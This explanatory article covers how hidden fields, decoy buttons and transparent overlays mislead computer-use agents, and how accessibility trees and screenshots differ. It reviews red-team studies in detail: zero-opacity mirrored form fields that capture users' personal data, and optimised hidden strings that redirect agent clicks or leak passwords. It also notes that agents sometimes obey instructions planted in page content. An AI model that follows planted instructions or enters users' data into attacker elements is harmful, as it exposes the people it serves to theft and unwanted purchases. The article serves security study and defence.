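# Phantom interface elements and computer-use agents: hidden controls, decoys and redirected clicks

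## How computer-use agents read an interface and act on it

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out a task by observing a graphical interface and sending it clicks, keystrokes or browser commands. People use these agents to search, fill in forms, shop and manage accounts. Designers made the interfaces for people, but the agent reads them through a screenshot or a text description that the browser supplies. Either one can mislead the agent into pressing something its user did not intend.

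Suppose a shopper asks an agent to enter a delivery address on a checkout page and press "Place order". The form may contain an extra field that the page's styling keeps off the screen. The shopper never sees it, but the agent finds it in the page's code, with a label that makes it look compulsory, and enters the shopper's phone number. The page may instead have a second button, larger than the real one, that looks like the last step of the checkout but starts a paid subscription. Or the agent may click accurately on the right button, but a transparent layer on top of it receives the click. This last problem is hard to fix through training because the agent made no error of judgement.

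### The loop

All of these agents work in a loop. *OSWORLD* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 369 tasks on real desktop software, describes this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard way to model decisions under incomplete information. At each step the computer is in some state *s*. The agent receives only an observation *o* of that state, such as a screenshot, and chooses an action *a*, which puts the computer in a new state. The loop repeats until the agent declares the task finished or impossible, or runs out of steps (15 in the paper's experiments). The state is only partially observable because a page contains much more than any one observation captures. Even when a button is in plain view, the agent can see how it looks but not what it will do.

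*Computer use*, Google's developer guide for its Gemini models, describes a loop in which the developer's program sends the model the user's request and a screenshot. The model returns a proposed action, such as a click at x = 450, y = 120 on a grid that runs from 0 to 1,000 in each direction, whatever the screen size. On a screen of 1,440 by 900 pixels, the program converts this to pixel (648, 108), clicks there and sends the model a new screenshot.

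The model only proposes an action, and ordinary software carries it out some time after the agent's last look at the screen. In *Atomicity for Agents*, a study of browser agents on changing pages, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that this delay, the observation-to-action gap, can last seconds because the model has to reason in between.

Before an agent can act, it must turn an intention such as "press Submit" into a specific element or screen position, a step researchers call grounding. An agent can reason well and still fail at this step. In the OSWorld tests of 2024, the best model completed 12.24% of the tasks, against more than 72% for people, and Xie and colleagues attributed this mainly to poor grounding and limited knowledge of how applications work. Developers have long since replaced those models, but the difficulty remained in October 2025, when Vardanyan (2025), in *Building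 Browser Agents*, tested OpenAI's Atlas browser on a calendar with day cells 24 pixels wide. Atlas often failed to select the right day and sometimes spent several minutes on it. Vardanyan founded a company that builds a browser agent, so his comparisons with rivals call for some caution, but his account of how the parts work is unusually detailed.

### What the agent receives and what it sends back

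The Document Object Model (DOM) is the browser's live tree of everything on a page, visible or not. It is very wordy. In Vardanyan's example, a form field for "Total Weight (kg)" takes more than 100 lines of code, most of them wrappers and styling hooks.

The accessibility tree is a much shorter list of roles, names and states that a browser or operating system exposes to screen readers, the programs that read an interface aloud to blind users. In this list, the same weight field takes up two lines, one for a heading and one for a text box with its label and a note that the field is required. The browser derives the list from the page's markup, including ARIA attributes, which are labels that developers write for assistive software. Whoever writes the page therefore writes much of the description that the agent relies on.

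A screenshot of the rendered page or desktop preserves layout, but the model must work out which shapes are controls and exactly where they are. Set-of-marks is meant to help with this. Software finds the clickable elements, draws a numbered label on each in the screenshot, and usually supplies a matching text list. The model answers "click 5" and the software looks up element 5. According to Vardanyan, this works well for a handful of buttons, but on a page with hundreds, the labels overlap until the model can't read the image.

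The agent's actions also take different forms. An element-level action addresses a specific element in the page's structure ("click reference 5"). A coordinate action addresses a screen position, and the click goes to whatever element is there when it arrives. Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, the documentation for the tool its Claude models use to operate web pages, recommends element references wherever the page has a usable accessibility tree, because references, unlike pixel positions, survive layout shifts. It recommends coordinates for content that the tree fails to describe, such as drawing canvases and remote-desktop windows. Playwright's *Keyboard & Mouse*, from the makers of a widely used browser automation library, gives much the same advice. This advice concerns reliability on honest pages and doesn't help an agent tell a fake button from a real one, since references to both are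 equally stable.

Software can also use a hit test, a query that returns which element would receive a click at a given point. A hit test can detect a change that a position check would miss. Sample code in OpenAI's guide to computer use compares the planned click with the outline of the permitted control a second time, just before clicking, because the page may have changed since the approval. If a transparent layer slid over a control that had not moved, the click would pass that comparison, but a hit test would return the layer.

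### Which products read what

Several developers offer more than one way for a model to read and operate an interface. Anthropic's browser tool, in the version with August 2026 in its identifier, gives Claude both the accessibility tree and screenshots, and Claude switches between element references and coordinates depending on the page. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the counterpart for whole desktops, uses screenshots and coordinates. OpenAI offers one toolset with screenshots and mouse or keyboard actions, and another that returns page text with a list of controls. For GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, OpenAI recommends a third approach, in which the model writes short programs that operate the interface and sees whatever they return, including screenshots. Google's tool takes screenshots and returns coordinates for browsers, phones and desktops. Playwright MCP, a connector through which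 a language model can drive a browser, reads the accessibility tree instead and needs no vision model. Playwright lists clicking by coordinates as an optional feature.

These are building blocks for programmers, and it is harder to establish how finished consumer products read an interface. Vardanyan thought that Atlas behaved like an agent driven by screenshots, while OpenAI told website owners on its *Publishers and Developers* page that Atlas used ARIA labels and roles to interpret page structure and interactive elements. Both could be right if Atlas combined the two methods. A successor has since replaced Atlas, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in July in *OpenAI's browser isn't dead, it just moved to the ChatGPT app*, and what Atlas read may not be what the ChatGPT app reads.

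### Phantom elements and the errors they cause

A phantom element is an interface element that misleads an agent, either because what the screen shows, what the code describes and what receives the click do not match, or because the element imitates a useful control. The term covers the things that went wrong at the checkout.

The off-screen field is a hidden element, which an agent can read in the page's code or accessibility tree but a person cannot see. The subscription button is a decoy control, a visible element that looks like the control the task needs but does something else. The transparent layer causes click redirection, in which an overlay or a change in the page makes one element receive a click aimed at another. An agent that works only from screenshots never receives the hidden field, but it can still mistake the decoy for the real control, as a person can. Redirection is most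 obvious with coordinate actions, though Jiang and colleagues warn that element-level actions can be redirected too.

The plainest resulting error is a wrong click, which may do nothing or may confirm a purchase.

An agent can also type data into the wrong field. A hidden field can cause this directly, and a misdirected click can cause it because typed text goes wherever the keyboard focus is. Claude can return a click and the typing that follows it as one batch, which the developer's program runs without showing the model the screen in between. Anthropic tells developers to stop a batch as soon as an action fails, but a click on the wrong element doesn't register as a failure, so the typing goes ahead.

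A click can also take the agent to the wrong page. This error tends to grow because the agent's next observation comes from that page. Jiang and colleagues describe such a detour as a stepping stone that gives an attacker more influence over everything that follows.

Finally, the agent may waste its steps closing a pop-up that keeps coming back, or pressing a dead button again and again, until it hits its step limit and the task fails. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes carries on as if an action had worked without checking the result, so a mistake at step 3 may not show until much later. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* says that when clicks miss, forms stay empty, buttons go unpressed and whole workflows fail.

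### Attacks, accidents and planted instructions

None of this requires an attacker. Jiang and colleagues document a case on the Forbes homepage. A moment after the page first rendered and looked ready to read, an advertisement loaded over part of it, so a click meant for the article could land on the advertisement and open the advertiser's page. A person would notice the change and wait. Cookie banners, rotating carousels and late-loading content that pushes the page down can also misdirect an agent's clicks. Poor markup causes a different problem. Vardanyan found that even well-known form builders leave buttons without labels in the accessibility tree, so an agent that relies on the tree has to guess what the buttons do.

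A deliberate attack uses the same mechanisms. Jiang and colleagues assume an attacker who controls a website that the agent visits, perhaps after following a search result or an advertisement. The attacker can change the page's content, scripts and timing, but has no access to the agent, its model or the user's computer, and the page must keep working normally for human visitors. Such an attack can look exactly like sloppy web design, and it may be impossible to tell the two apart from a single misdirected click. The result is the same for the shopper, but the difference matters greatly for estimating risk, because accidents happen at whatever rate ordinary design produces them, while an attacker can choose to cause wrong clicks where they are most useful to the attacker.

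Indirect prompt injection is a better-known way for a page to mislead an agent, and it overlaps with the use of phantom interface elements. An attacker places instructions in content that an AI system reads, hoping the system will obey them as if they came from its user. The instructions may be in text that people can't see, such as white letters on a white background. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude sometimes follows instructions in page content even when they conflict with the user's.

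A hidden element can carry such an instruction, which makes it both a phantom element and a prompt injection. But a phantom element may contain no instruction. The decoy button at the checkout just looks like the right button, and the transparent layer need not contain any text. Jiang and colleagues exclude prompt injection from their study, and in their scenarios the agent is trying to follow the user's request when it goes wrong. Anthropic runs classifiers over the page text and screenshots that its tool returns, and Google offers an optional scan of screenshots for hidden adversarial instructions. Both defences look for planted commands, and a transparent layer without text contains none.

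### Counting successful attacks

Most experiments on these problems report an attack success rate, the share of trials or steps in which the agent does what the attacker intended. The same behavior can produce very different rates depending on which is counted. If a task takes 15 steps and the agent falls for a decoy at one of them in every trial, the attack success rate is 100% per trial but 6.7% per step.

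A low click rate per step can still produce a high rate per task. If a pop-up appears at every step and the agent clicks it 5% of the time, the chance of at least one bad click in 15 steps is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%, assuming that the steps are independent (they probably aren't, quite). The reported rate also depends on how repeated trials are counted. If an attack works in 20% of runs and an experimenter runs each task five times, the rate per run is 20%, but the rate is about 67% if a task counts as compromised whenever any of its five runs goes wrong, again assuming independence.

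The definition of a successful attack varies too. For Jiang and colleagues, it can be enough that the agent interacts with a different element from the one it intended. Researchers studying data theft could reasonably count an attack as successful only once the data had left the page, which would give a lower success rate for the same behaviour. Results also depend on the agent's competence, since an agent that gets stuck at the login screen never reaches the trap and is scored as safe unless the experimenter excludes such runs.

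Vardanyan argues that even a 1% vulnerability rate is unacceptable for an agent with full access to someone's bank, email and employer's systems. The risk depends on whether that rate is per task or per click. A user who gives the agent one exposed task a week might go a year or two without trouble if the rate is 1% per task. At 1% per click, the chance of at least one hijacked click in the first hundred is about 63%.

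## What accessibility trees and screenshots show and leave out

A browser builds both the accessibility tree and the on-screen image from the same DOM, using different rules for each. Those rules explain how the shopper's agent could find a phone field that the shopper never saw. Most of them exist to help people, so nobody can simply remove the mismatches.

### How the browser draws the page

Chrome for Developers' *RenderingNG architecture* describes the stages in which Chrome draws a page. The style stage applies CSS, the language that controls a page's appearance, to the elements of the DOM. The layout stage then determines the elements' sizes and positions. After Chrome updates the scroll position, the paint stage produces a list of drawing commands, which Chrome passes to the software that assembles the final image.

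A screenshot captures only the final result of this process. It records the colour of each pixel but not which elements produced that colour.

Elements can disappear from the image at different stages of rendering. An element with the CSS setting display:none never gets a box in the layout. One positioned far to the left gets a box outside the window. An element at zero opacity has a normal box in a normal place but adds nothing to the image. Chrome finds the target of a click with a hit test. Chrome for Developers' *RenderingNG deep-dive* explains that Chrome updates the same rendering data for a hit test as for a new image, so an element that has a box can take a click even if nobody can see it.

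### How the browser builds the accessibility tree

The accessibility tree depends on the same styles and layout as the pixels, but the browser then processes the two separately. *Blink Accessibility* documents the steps in Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google builds Chrome. When something on the page changes, the browser queues the change and waits until layout has settled, because a half-finished layout could give inconsistent results. It then updates the affected nodes, working out their roles, names and states and deciding which ones to leave out. Next it freezes the tree to prevent changes while it copies the updates into a compact format. It sends them to the browser's main process, which keeps a copy of the whole tree. Screen readers and agents that use the operating system's accessibility interface get their information from that copy. Mozilla describes a similar arrangement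 in Firefox, where the main process mirrors the trees of the separate page processes.

The World Wide Web Consortium's standard *Core Accessibility API Mappings 1.1* (2017) describes the accessibility tree as roughly a subset of the DOM. It isn't an exact subset because CSS can insert text that has no DOM node but can still appear in the tree.

Chromium leaves out of the accessibility tree any node that the page hides with display:none or visibility:hidden, and everything inside an element marked aria-hidden. It also drops clutter such as white space, plain wrappers and labels that repeat a control's name. The exception is a node with keyboard focus, which always stays in, whatever its markup, so that screen-reader users can still work with the control they have landed on. The listed reasons for leaving a node out do not include zero opacity or an off-screen position, which explains why many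 hidden elements remain in the tree.

The browser computes a control's name separately from what it paints on the screen, and the two don't have to match. According to Chromium's *How Chrome Accessibility Works, Part 2*, the browser checks attributes such as aria-label, which contains a name, and aria-labelledby, which points to another element whose text serves as the name. W3C allows a name to come from visible text or from something invisible, such as an icon's text alternative.

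Desktop programs also publish accessibility trees. Before operating systems supported this, screen readers had to guess, for instance, that a row of words near the top of a window was a menu. A model working from a screenshot now makes much the same guess. Windows has UI Automation and macOS has the AX API. On Linux, programs expose their controls through the ATK interface, and the AT-SPI service gathers the information for programs that request it. Android has its own accessibility interface, to which Chromium also maps web pages. In the OSWorld benchmark, Xie and colleagues used AT-SPI on Ubuntu and PyWinAuto, a Python library, on Windows.

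Under the W3C accessibility mappings, macOS puts a control's name in one property if the name appears on the screen and in another if it doesn't, while Windows uses a single Name property for both. An agent on a Mac could therefore tell when a button's name is not its visible label, if the agent's software passes on the distinction.

### Eight elements on a checkout page

The table shows how a browser handles eight elements on a checkout page. The last column gives the result of an ordinary mouse click at the element's position. The transparent layer is a zero-opacity element that covers a second, ordinary button.

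| Element | In the DOM? | In the accessibility tree? | In the screenshot? | Receives the click? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary "Place order" button | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Button at zero opacity | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Button with display:none | Yes | No, but its text can still name another element | No | No |
| Button marked aria-hidden | Yes | No, unless it has keyboard focus | Yes | Yes |
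| Phone field positioned off-screen | Yes | Yes | No | No, but the keyboard can reach it |
| Button that shows "Place order" but has the accessible name "Save for later" | Yes | Yes, as "Save for later" | Yes, as "Place order" | Yes |
| "Apply coupon" button drawn on a canvas | Only the canvas | No entry for the button | Yes | The canvas receives it |
| Transparent layer over a button | Yes | Depends on its markup | No, only the button beneath shows | Yes, and the button gets nothing |

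An element at zero opacity is invisible but still registers pointer events and can take keyboard focus, according to *opacity CSS property* on MDN, Mozilla's reference site for web developers. The documentation for Ionic, a toolkit for building apps, adds that a screen reader acknowledges such an element. Aria-hidden does the reverse, removing a button from the tree but leaving it visible and working on the screen, because ARIA attributes change neither how an element looks nor what it does (O'Hara, 2018, *Know your ARIA*). A person could see and press that button, but an agent reading only the tree would not know it was there.

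For years, browser custom determined whether invisible elements took clicks. Lilley (2025) pointed out in a W3C discussion that the opacity specification did not mention hit testing, the process that determines which element receives a click, and that existing browser behaviour was the only definition. W3C's *Impact of masks on hit-testing needs to be specified* records that the CSS working group resolved the same day, 7 May 2025, to specify that opacity has no effect on hit testing. Browsers already agreed on this but differed on masks, which hide parts of an element. Safari's engine still let the hidden parts take clicks, while Chrome did not. The group decided that masks should have no effect either, which required changes to Chrome and Firefox. Until all browsers follow the decision, the same click on the same page can land on different elements in different browsers.

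W3C's *Examples of Included in the accessibility tree* describes a case much like the off-screen field, in which a heading moved thousands of units above the top of the page stays in the tree. A mouse can't reach an element placed there, but *Hiding DOM elements*, from the documentation of the JavaScript accessibility library ally.js, lists such elements as reachable by keyboard. An agent can therefore still enter the shopper's phone number in the field.

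However, scrolling can bring some off-screen elements into view, such as those further down a long page. Playwright's *Supported click scenarios*, an older set of developer notes, describes how the library scrolls a target into the window before clicking if it can.

The canvas button has no element of its own because a canvas is a single drawing surface. Vardanyan names Google Sheets, Figma and Canva as products that work mainly this way. Numbered labels fail on them because the labeling software has no elements to number, but coordinate actions still work. The click goes to the canvas, and the page's code determines what was drawn there. Vardanyan's conclusion that screenshot-based interaction fails on these products therefore seems too strong.

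A transparent layer over a button may be missing from the accessibility tree as well as the screenshot. According to the W3C mappings, browsers generally trim whatever they can from the tree, and a plain layer with no role and no text is a natural candidate for removal. If it is removed, the button beneath still appears correctly in both, so an agent can compare the two carefully and find nothing wrong.

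### Invisible to whom?

Tools define visibility differently. Under W3C's strict definition, content is visible if making it fully transparent would change any pixel in a part of the page that the user can see or scroll to, so a zero-opacity button is not visible. Playwright counts the button as visible because its test requires only that an element have a box of non-zero size and not be set to visibility:hidden. Puppeteer's *ElementHandle.isVisible() method*, from another browser automation library, also ignores opacity. Cypress' *Interacting with Elements*, the guide to a web testing tool, lists zero-opacity elements as hidden when a test checks visibility. A developer who requests only visible elements may therefore get the zero-opacity button with one library but not with another.

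Chromium's *Offscreen, Invisible and Size* describes two marks that the browser can attach to a node, "offscreen" if the node has been clipped or scrolled out of view and "invisible" if the page has deliberately hidden it, including by setting its opacity to zero. These marks help an agent only if it receives them. In the tree snapshots that Vardanyan describes, each entry has a role, a label, a description and the focus state, so a button with zero opacity would look the same as an ordinary one.

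### Why honest pages hide things

Deleting every hidden element before the agent sees the page is a problem because ordinary websites are full of them.

Some hidden elements are meant for people who can't see the screen or don't use a mouse. A skip link lets keyboard users jump past the navigation, and designers usually keep it out of sight until it receives focus. web.dev's *Hiding and updating content*, a guide from Google, shows a common style rule that moves text 10,000 pixels to the left so that only screen readers find it. If a button shows just a dustbin icon, the word "Delete" may exist only in hidden text like this, and an agent needs that word as much as a blind user does.

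Some elements are hidden only until they are needed. Indiana University's *Hidden content and web page accessibility* describes a mobile menu that stays hidden until the user taps a button. Chromium keeps such menus in its internal tree even while they are hidden, so that it can announce them properly when they open. A panel that fades in starts at zero opacity, so an agent that inspects the page during the fade will find a harmless element in the same state as a malicious one. The Indiana guide also mentions marking the page behind an open dialog as aria-hidden, so that screen-reader users don't navigate into it.

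Even a transparent control on top of a visible one can be good practice. Web designers often place a real checkbox or file-upload control, at zero opacity, over a more attractive drawing of one. The user appears to click on the drawing, but the real control receives the click. This design relies on opacity not affecting hit testing, which one participant in the W3C discussion called "a feature more than a bug".

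In the weight field that Vardanyan took from an online form, the accessibility tree and the page differ in both directions without any intent to deceive. The page shows an asterisk after "Total Weight (kg)", while the tree contains "Required question", the label a developer attached to the asterisk. The tree omits the placeholder "Your answer", which is in the code but marked aria-hidden. A filter that treated every difference between the code and the screen as suspicious would flag this form twice and would probably discard "Required question", the more useful of the two labels.

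A filter that removes hidden elements from the page itself may keep menus from opening, and it breaks styled checkboxes that rely on a hidden input. If the filter removes hidden elements only from the list that the agent reads, the page still works but the agent loses information. A filter that relied on Chromium's "offscreen" mark would also remove everything the user had not yet scrolled to, which on a long checkout page may include the "Place order" button.

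A more careful filter could drop hidden controls but keep hidden text that names a visible one. W3C gives an example of why it should, in which a heading hidden with display:none is absent from the tree but supplies the name of another heading that is present. This filter would keep the dustbin's label, but it would also keep a false label, so it would need some other way to tell true labels from false ones.

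### What each input costs

Even without an attacker, a tree is only as good as the page's markup. Besides the unlabelled buttons, Vardanyan found tooltips and help text that developers had placed at the end of the page's code, with no reference to the field they explain. This text appears beside the field on screen but may come hundreds of lines later in the tree. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, a study of how agents respond to manipulative design, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in their review of earlier work that agents reading the DOM tend to process elements in code order rather than by visual prominence.

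An accessibility tree doesn't necessarily show which of several overlapping elements is on top. If a dialog is open and the developer hasn't marked the page behind it as inactive, the tree lists the page's buttons alongside the dialog's. Vardanyan reports that an agent may then try to click the buttons behind the dialog. People don't make this mistake because they can see that the dialog covers the page.

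Trees can also be slow to fetch. In an early Chromium design, the browser had to request nodes one at a time from the page's process. Most requests took about a millisecond, but screen readers made thousands in a row, so even medium-sized pages took 10 seconds or more to load. Chromium therefore keeps a complete copy of the tree in the main process. Reading from the copy is fast, but it uses more memory, and maintaining it can make the page stutter. If a large hidden section appears, the browser may have to rebuild and send every node inside it.

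The browser's copy of the accessibility tree is always slightly out of date. Chromium's engineers consider the delay insignificant in practice and point out that the picture on the screen also usually lags behind the page, by 10 to 20 milliseconds. That is reasonable for a person, but if an agent acts three seconds after observing the page, the gap is at least 150 times as long as the screen's lag, so most of the staleness comes from the agent rather than the browser. During that gap, the page may remove the node the agent has chosen or change its label. Vardanyan considers element references stable enough for short sequences of actions, and his agent tracks versions of them.

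Another drawback of accessibility trees is their length. Even a condensed tree contains a lot of text when a page is busy or a desktop has several programs open. Xie and colleagues listed these long trees among the difficulties of their benchmark, along with screenshots at up to 4K resolution.

Screenshots avoid the problem of bad markup but have problems of their own, the best documented of which is small targets. Vardanyan reported in late 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, which can outline objects in an image, failed to place those outlines reliably on dense grids of small elements. Google has released newer models since. Vardanyan also describes a workaround in which software draws a chessboard over the screenshot and the model outputs the label of a square, such as "4x7". It also did badly on dense grids, because a square large enough to label easily can contain several small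 buttons.

In the 2024 OSWorld tests, higher screenshot resolution and a longer record of earlier steps improved results, in some cases doubling them, but also took up more of the model's limited input. Screenshots at any resolution leave out what is under a dialog, below the edge of the window or inside a closed menu.

Vision models can also misinterpret visible elements. Tang and colleagues argue that agents that use these models often fail to group related elements, so they may focus on a brightly coloured button and miss the less prominent opt-out link beside it.

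It is hard to say which input produces better agents. Xie and colleagues tested models in 2024 with screenshots alone, accessibility trees alone, both together, and screenshots with numbered labels. The extra information helped some models and misled others. The result is now mostly of historical interest, but it is evidence against assuming that more input is always better.

In a newer test, Vardanyan's agent, which combines tree snapshots with selective use of screenshots, completed about 85% of 53 challenges in the WebGames benchmark, compared with about 50% reported for earlier browser agents and 95.7% for people. But he was testing his own product, and it differed from the earlier agents in its tools and instructions as well as its inputs. Showing that the combination of inputs caused the improvement would require running the same agent on the same tasks with one input removed at a time.

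### Using both, and what happens when they disagree

Even without a benchmark, the table still gives good reason to combine screenshots and accessibility trees. The screenshot shows the canvas button and the aria-hidden one, while the tree includes the dustbin's name and the controls further down the page. An agent needs both to detect some problems. For example, the "Save for later" button looks normal in the tree and on the screen, so an agent has to compare the two to notice that the labels conflict.

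An agent that notices a button's on-screen label differs from its label in the accessibility tree must decide which to believe, and no fixed rule works. Trusting the screen is right if a developer copied an old button and forgot to change its aria-label, but wrong for an unfamiliar icon whose only clear description is in the tree. Neither label determines what the button does. An agent could reasonably take a chance on a link to the help page, but when a button might place an order, the disagreement seems a good enough reason to stop and ask.

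The accessibility tree and the screenshot can conflict on a page with no errors if they are captured at different times. Chromium guarantees that its copy of the tree is a complete and internally consistent snapshot, but not that it matches the screenshot. If an agent's software fetches the tree and takes the screenshot a moment later, a banner may load in between. The agent then sees a banner with no entry in the tree, as it would with a canvas drawing or an aria-hidden element. Capturing both again would usually show whether timing was the cause, but it takes another step.

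Matching an entry in the accessibility tree to a place in the screenshot can also go wrong. Software usually matches them using the box that the browser reports for each node, but Chromium sometimes reports a box where nothing is visible. If a node has no size and no children to give it one, Chromium assigns it the box of the nearest ancestor that has a size. If an ancestor clips a node completely, Chromium moves the node's box to the ancestor's nearest edge and makes it one pixel wide or high. This is useful for screen readers, and Chromium marks the sizeless nodes as off-screen. But software that ignored the marks and drew numbered labels from these boxes could put a hidden control's number on top of a visible button. A model that read the screenshot correctly and chose the number beside "Place order" would then select the hidden control.

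## Experiments with elements that only the agent can read

*EIA* (Environmental Injection Attack; Liao, Mo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an agent would type a user's personal details into a form field with zero opacity, which the agent could read but a person could not see. *MobileProbe* (2026), a study of attacks on phone agents, credits it as the first systematic work of this kind on web agents. The models in *EIA* are now old, but it is still the best place to start because its agent planned an action and chose an element in separate stages, so the results show which stage the hidden field affected.

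### An invisible copy of a form field

SeeAct, the agent that Liao and colleagues attacked, first looks at a screenshot and describes the next action in words, such as typing the recipient's name into the name field. It then reads the page's HTML as well and picks the element that matches the description. In slightly simplified notation, the two stages are

d = π₁(i, T, A)

(e, o, v) = π₂(i, h, d, T, A)

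where i is the screenshot, h the HTML, T the user's request and A the list of earlier actions. The description d comes out of the first stage and goes into the second, which returns an element e, an operation o such as typing, and the value v to type. The screenshot itself depends on the HTML because the browser draws it from there: i = φ(h), with φ standing for rendering.

The attacker adds an element to the page, which turns h into h*. The element's opacity α runs from 0 (invisible) to 1 (solid). At α = 0, the new screenshot looks almost the same as the old one, apart from any empty space the element takes up. The first stage therefore works normally, and the attack can enter only through the second:

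(e*, o*, v*) = π₂(i, h*, d, T, A)

If the attack works, the agent has correctly decided to type the recipient's name and then types it into the wrong field.

Liao and colleagues built the extra element in two ways. One was a new form whose text or aria-label described it as the right place for the name, email address or whatever the step called for. The other was a mirrored field, which copied the real field's style and naming and had an added label with the same claim. A script sent whatever the agent typed to an outside site after a one-second pause, then deleted the field from the page.

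The researchers also tried the fake in eight positions: three above the real field in the page's code, three below it, and the very top and bottom of the page. Positions are numbered from the real field, P₀, so P₊₁ is just above it and P₋₁ just below.

The test pages came from Mind2Web, a collection of 2,350 tasks that people wrote for 137 real websites. Liao and colleagues used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to find the steps that involved personal data, checked them by hand and kept 177. For each step, they rebuilt the page from a stored snapshot, supplied the earlier actions, planted the field and recorded what SeeAct did next. They counted an attack as successful if the agent chose the planted field and typed text more than 95% similar to the correct entry. The success rates are therefore per step and cover only steps where the agent had personal data to enter.

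With OpenAI's GPT-4V as the model, a mirrored field just above the real one succeeded in 70% of the steps (about 124 of 177), the highest rate in the study. The same copy succeeded in only 25% just below the real field and in 4% at the bottom of the page. Liao and colleagues suspect that the model favours whichever field it reads first. That can't fully explain the results, because the form with the claim in its text did about equally well just above the real field (67%) and just below it (66%). This form also had a higher average success rate over all eight positions, 45% compared with 38% for the mirrored field. But an attacker can choose the position, so the 70% is a better guide to the risk for this agent than any average.

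Every planted element included a sentence presenting it to the agent as the right one. Liao and colleagues report no condition in which the copy lacked this sentence, so the experiment can't separate the sentence's effect from that of the copy's resemblance to the real element. The difference matters for defence because a classifier that looks for planted instructions would find nothing in a copy without the sentence.

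They also conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable. The best attack on each model succeeded in 16% of steps for the small Llava-Mistral 7B, 49% for Llava-Qwen 72B and 70% for GPT-4V. But without any attack, these models got 10%, 55% and 78% of the steps right. Dividing the attack rate by the ordinary success rate gives about 0.9 for both of the larger models. Much of the apparent vulnerability may come from competence, since a model that can't fill in a real field will usually fail to fill in a fake one. The smallest model did slightly better with the fake field than with the real ones, perhaps because the fake field was clearly labeled.

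### The plan depended on the picture

Liao and colleagues also tried to steal the user's whole request, which can reveal more than any single form field. A request to book a flight, for example, may contain the dates, the route and an email address. They changed the text in the planted element to ask for the full request, but the success rate at zero opacity was 0%.

In some of these trials, SeeAct chose the planted field but typed the text its first stage had already selected, such as the email address. These attacks failed by the study's definition, although the email address would still have leaked.

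They then raised the opacity to 0.2, which made the text faint but readable to GPT-4V. The screenshot changed from i to i*, and the first stage now produced a corrupted plan:

d* = π₁(i*, T, A)

The success rate rose to 16% at the best position but stayed at zero for the two Llava models. Liao and colleagues attribute the zero rate to those models' weaker ability to read text in images and follow instructions. The higher rate required text that a person looking at the right part of the page could also see.

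So an element that was absent from the screenshot could corrupt SeeAct's choice of target, but not its plan. The phone field at the shopper's checkout might not have fooled SeeAct, because nothing in the screenshot would have led the first stage to propose typing a phone number. SeeAct has this protection because it separates planning from choosing a target. An agent that reads the HTML or the accessibility tree while planning doesn't have it.

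After an attack stole a personal detail, SeeAct nearly always got its next step right, partly because the fake field had deleted itself. A user would have had little reason to suspect anything. However, Liao and colleagues measured only one further step, and counted it as correct if it matched any of the remaining actions in the task. An agent could pass by moving on to the email field with the real name field still empty. On a live site, the form might then reject the submission, forcing the agent to go back and enter the name again. A stored snapshot can't show whether that would happen or whether the user would notice.

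VirusTotal, a service that scans for malicious web content, flagged none of the pages with planted elements. Warnings in the agent's instructions hardly changed the attack's success rates. A watchful person had a better chance of noticing the planted elements, because the automated insertion sometimes left an odd white gap on the page. Liao and colleagues prepared five pages on which the fake field was nearly or completely unnoticeable, in one case after adjusting its size and position by hand. SeeAct disclosed the personal data on four of these pages.

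### What a compromised website gains

The attack requires someone to put the hidden field on the page. Liao and colleagues assume this is either a malicious developer or an honest one who has unknowingly used a contaminated code library, and both happen in practice. But anyone who can add a hidden field to a checkout page can usually also add an ordinary malicious script that copies what people type into the real fields, without having to fool an agent.

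Liao and colleagues accept this, but reply that an ordinary script could not capture the full request because nobody types it into the page. That is a fair point, but it makes the 16% result more important than the 70% result, which was for data that a compromised site could have taken anyway. The 16% result was for data the site could not otherwise have had, and it required faintly visible text. A hidden field might also benefit the attacker by collecting details that the real form does not, but the mirrored fields in this study were only for details the agent was about to enter anyway.

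Later papers object more bluntly to the assumption that an attacker can control a site's HTML. *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments* (2025), which applies Liao and colleagues' term to a wider class of attacks, describes such control as often unrealistic, and *MIRAGE* (2026) calls it largely impractical. Both papers present their own image-based attacks, and the criticism helps make the case for them. *MIRAGE* also describes EIA as text laid conspicuously over the page, which fits the version at 0.2 opacity but not the invisible one.

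The objection is weaker where a site publishes content from strangers, because an advertiser or a commenter may be able to put text on a page without being able to read what visitors type into its forms. Two studies from 2025 tested such attacks on agents that read the accessibility tree.

### Text in the accessibility tree

In *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack*, Johnson, Pham and Le (2025) used strings optimised by computer search to make one particular model produce one particular command. Their agent ran on Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct inside BrowserGym, a framework that pastes the page's accessibility tree into the model's prompt. The model replies with a command, such as a click on element 142, and BrowserGym carries it out.

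The search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, changes the string piece by piece and keeps the changes that make the attacker's command more probable. To find a string that works whatever the user has asked for, Johnson and colleagues optimised it over many prompts at once:

minimise over x: −Σᵢ log p(y | preᵢ, x, postᵢ)

Here x is the planted string, y is the command the attacker wants, and preᵢ and postᵢ are the parts of the i-th prompt before and after the string. The researchers used 25 prompts for each site, each with a different user goal, and then tested the string on 200 goals.

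They did this for five real websites. On a tour company's site, the command was to click a banner advertisement, and on the site of Norway's mission to the United Nations, it was to click the link to the mission's Twitter page. The string for an online number game sent the agent to a blog, the one for Google Translate made it close the tab, and the one for Chess.com made it refuse the task as cheating. The lowest success rate was 83%, on the tour company's site. Each trial was a single model response, so the rate is per step.

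The links and the banner that the agent clicked were real and visible, and only the string that sent it there was meant to be hidden. Unlike SeeAct, this agent read the page's text before settling on a plan, and one string could replace whatever it would otherwise have done. The strings failed more often when the user's instruction had one obvious action, such as clicking a named logo, or when the model began by writing out its reasoning instead of giving a command.

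Johnson and colleagues also tested whether an agent could be made to leak passwords. They copied login pages and added a dialog box to each, to imitate a malicious browser extension. They optimised a single string on eight pages, and it made the agent send both the username and the password to an outside party on seven of them. On eleven new pages not used in the optimisation, it obtained both on three and at least one of the two on six. The objection to EIA applies here too, since an extension that can insert text into a login page can often read what someone types there.

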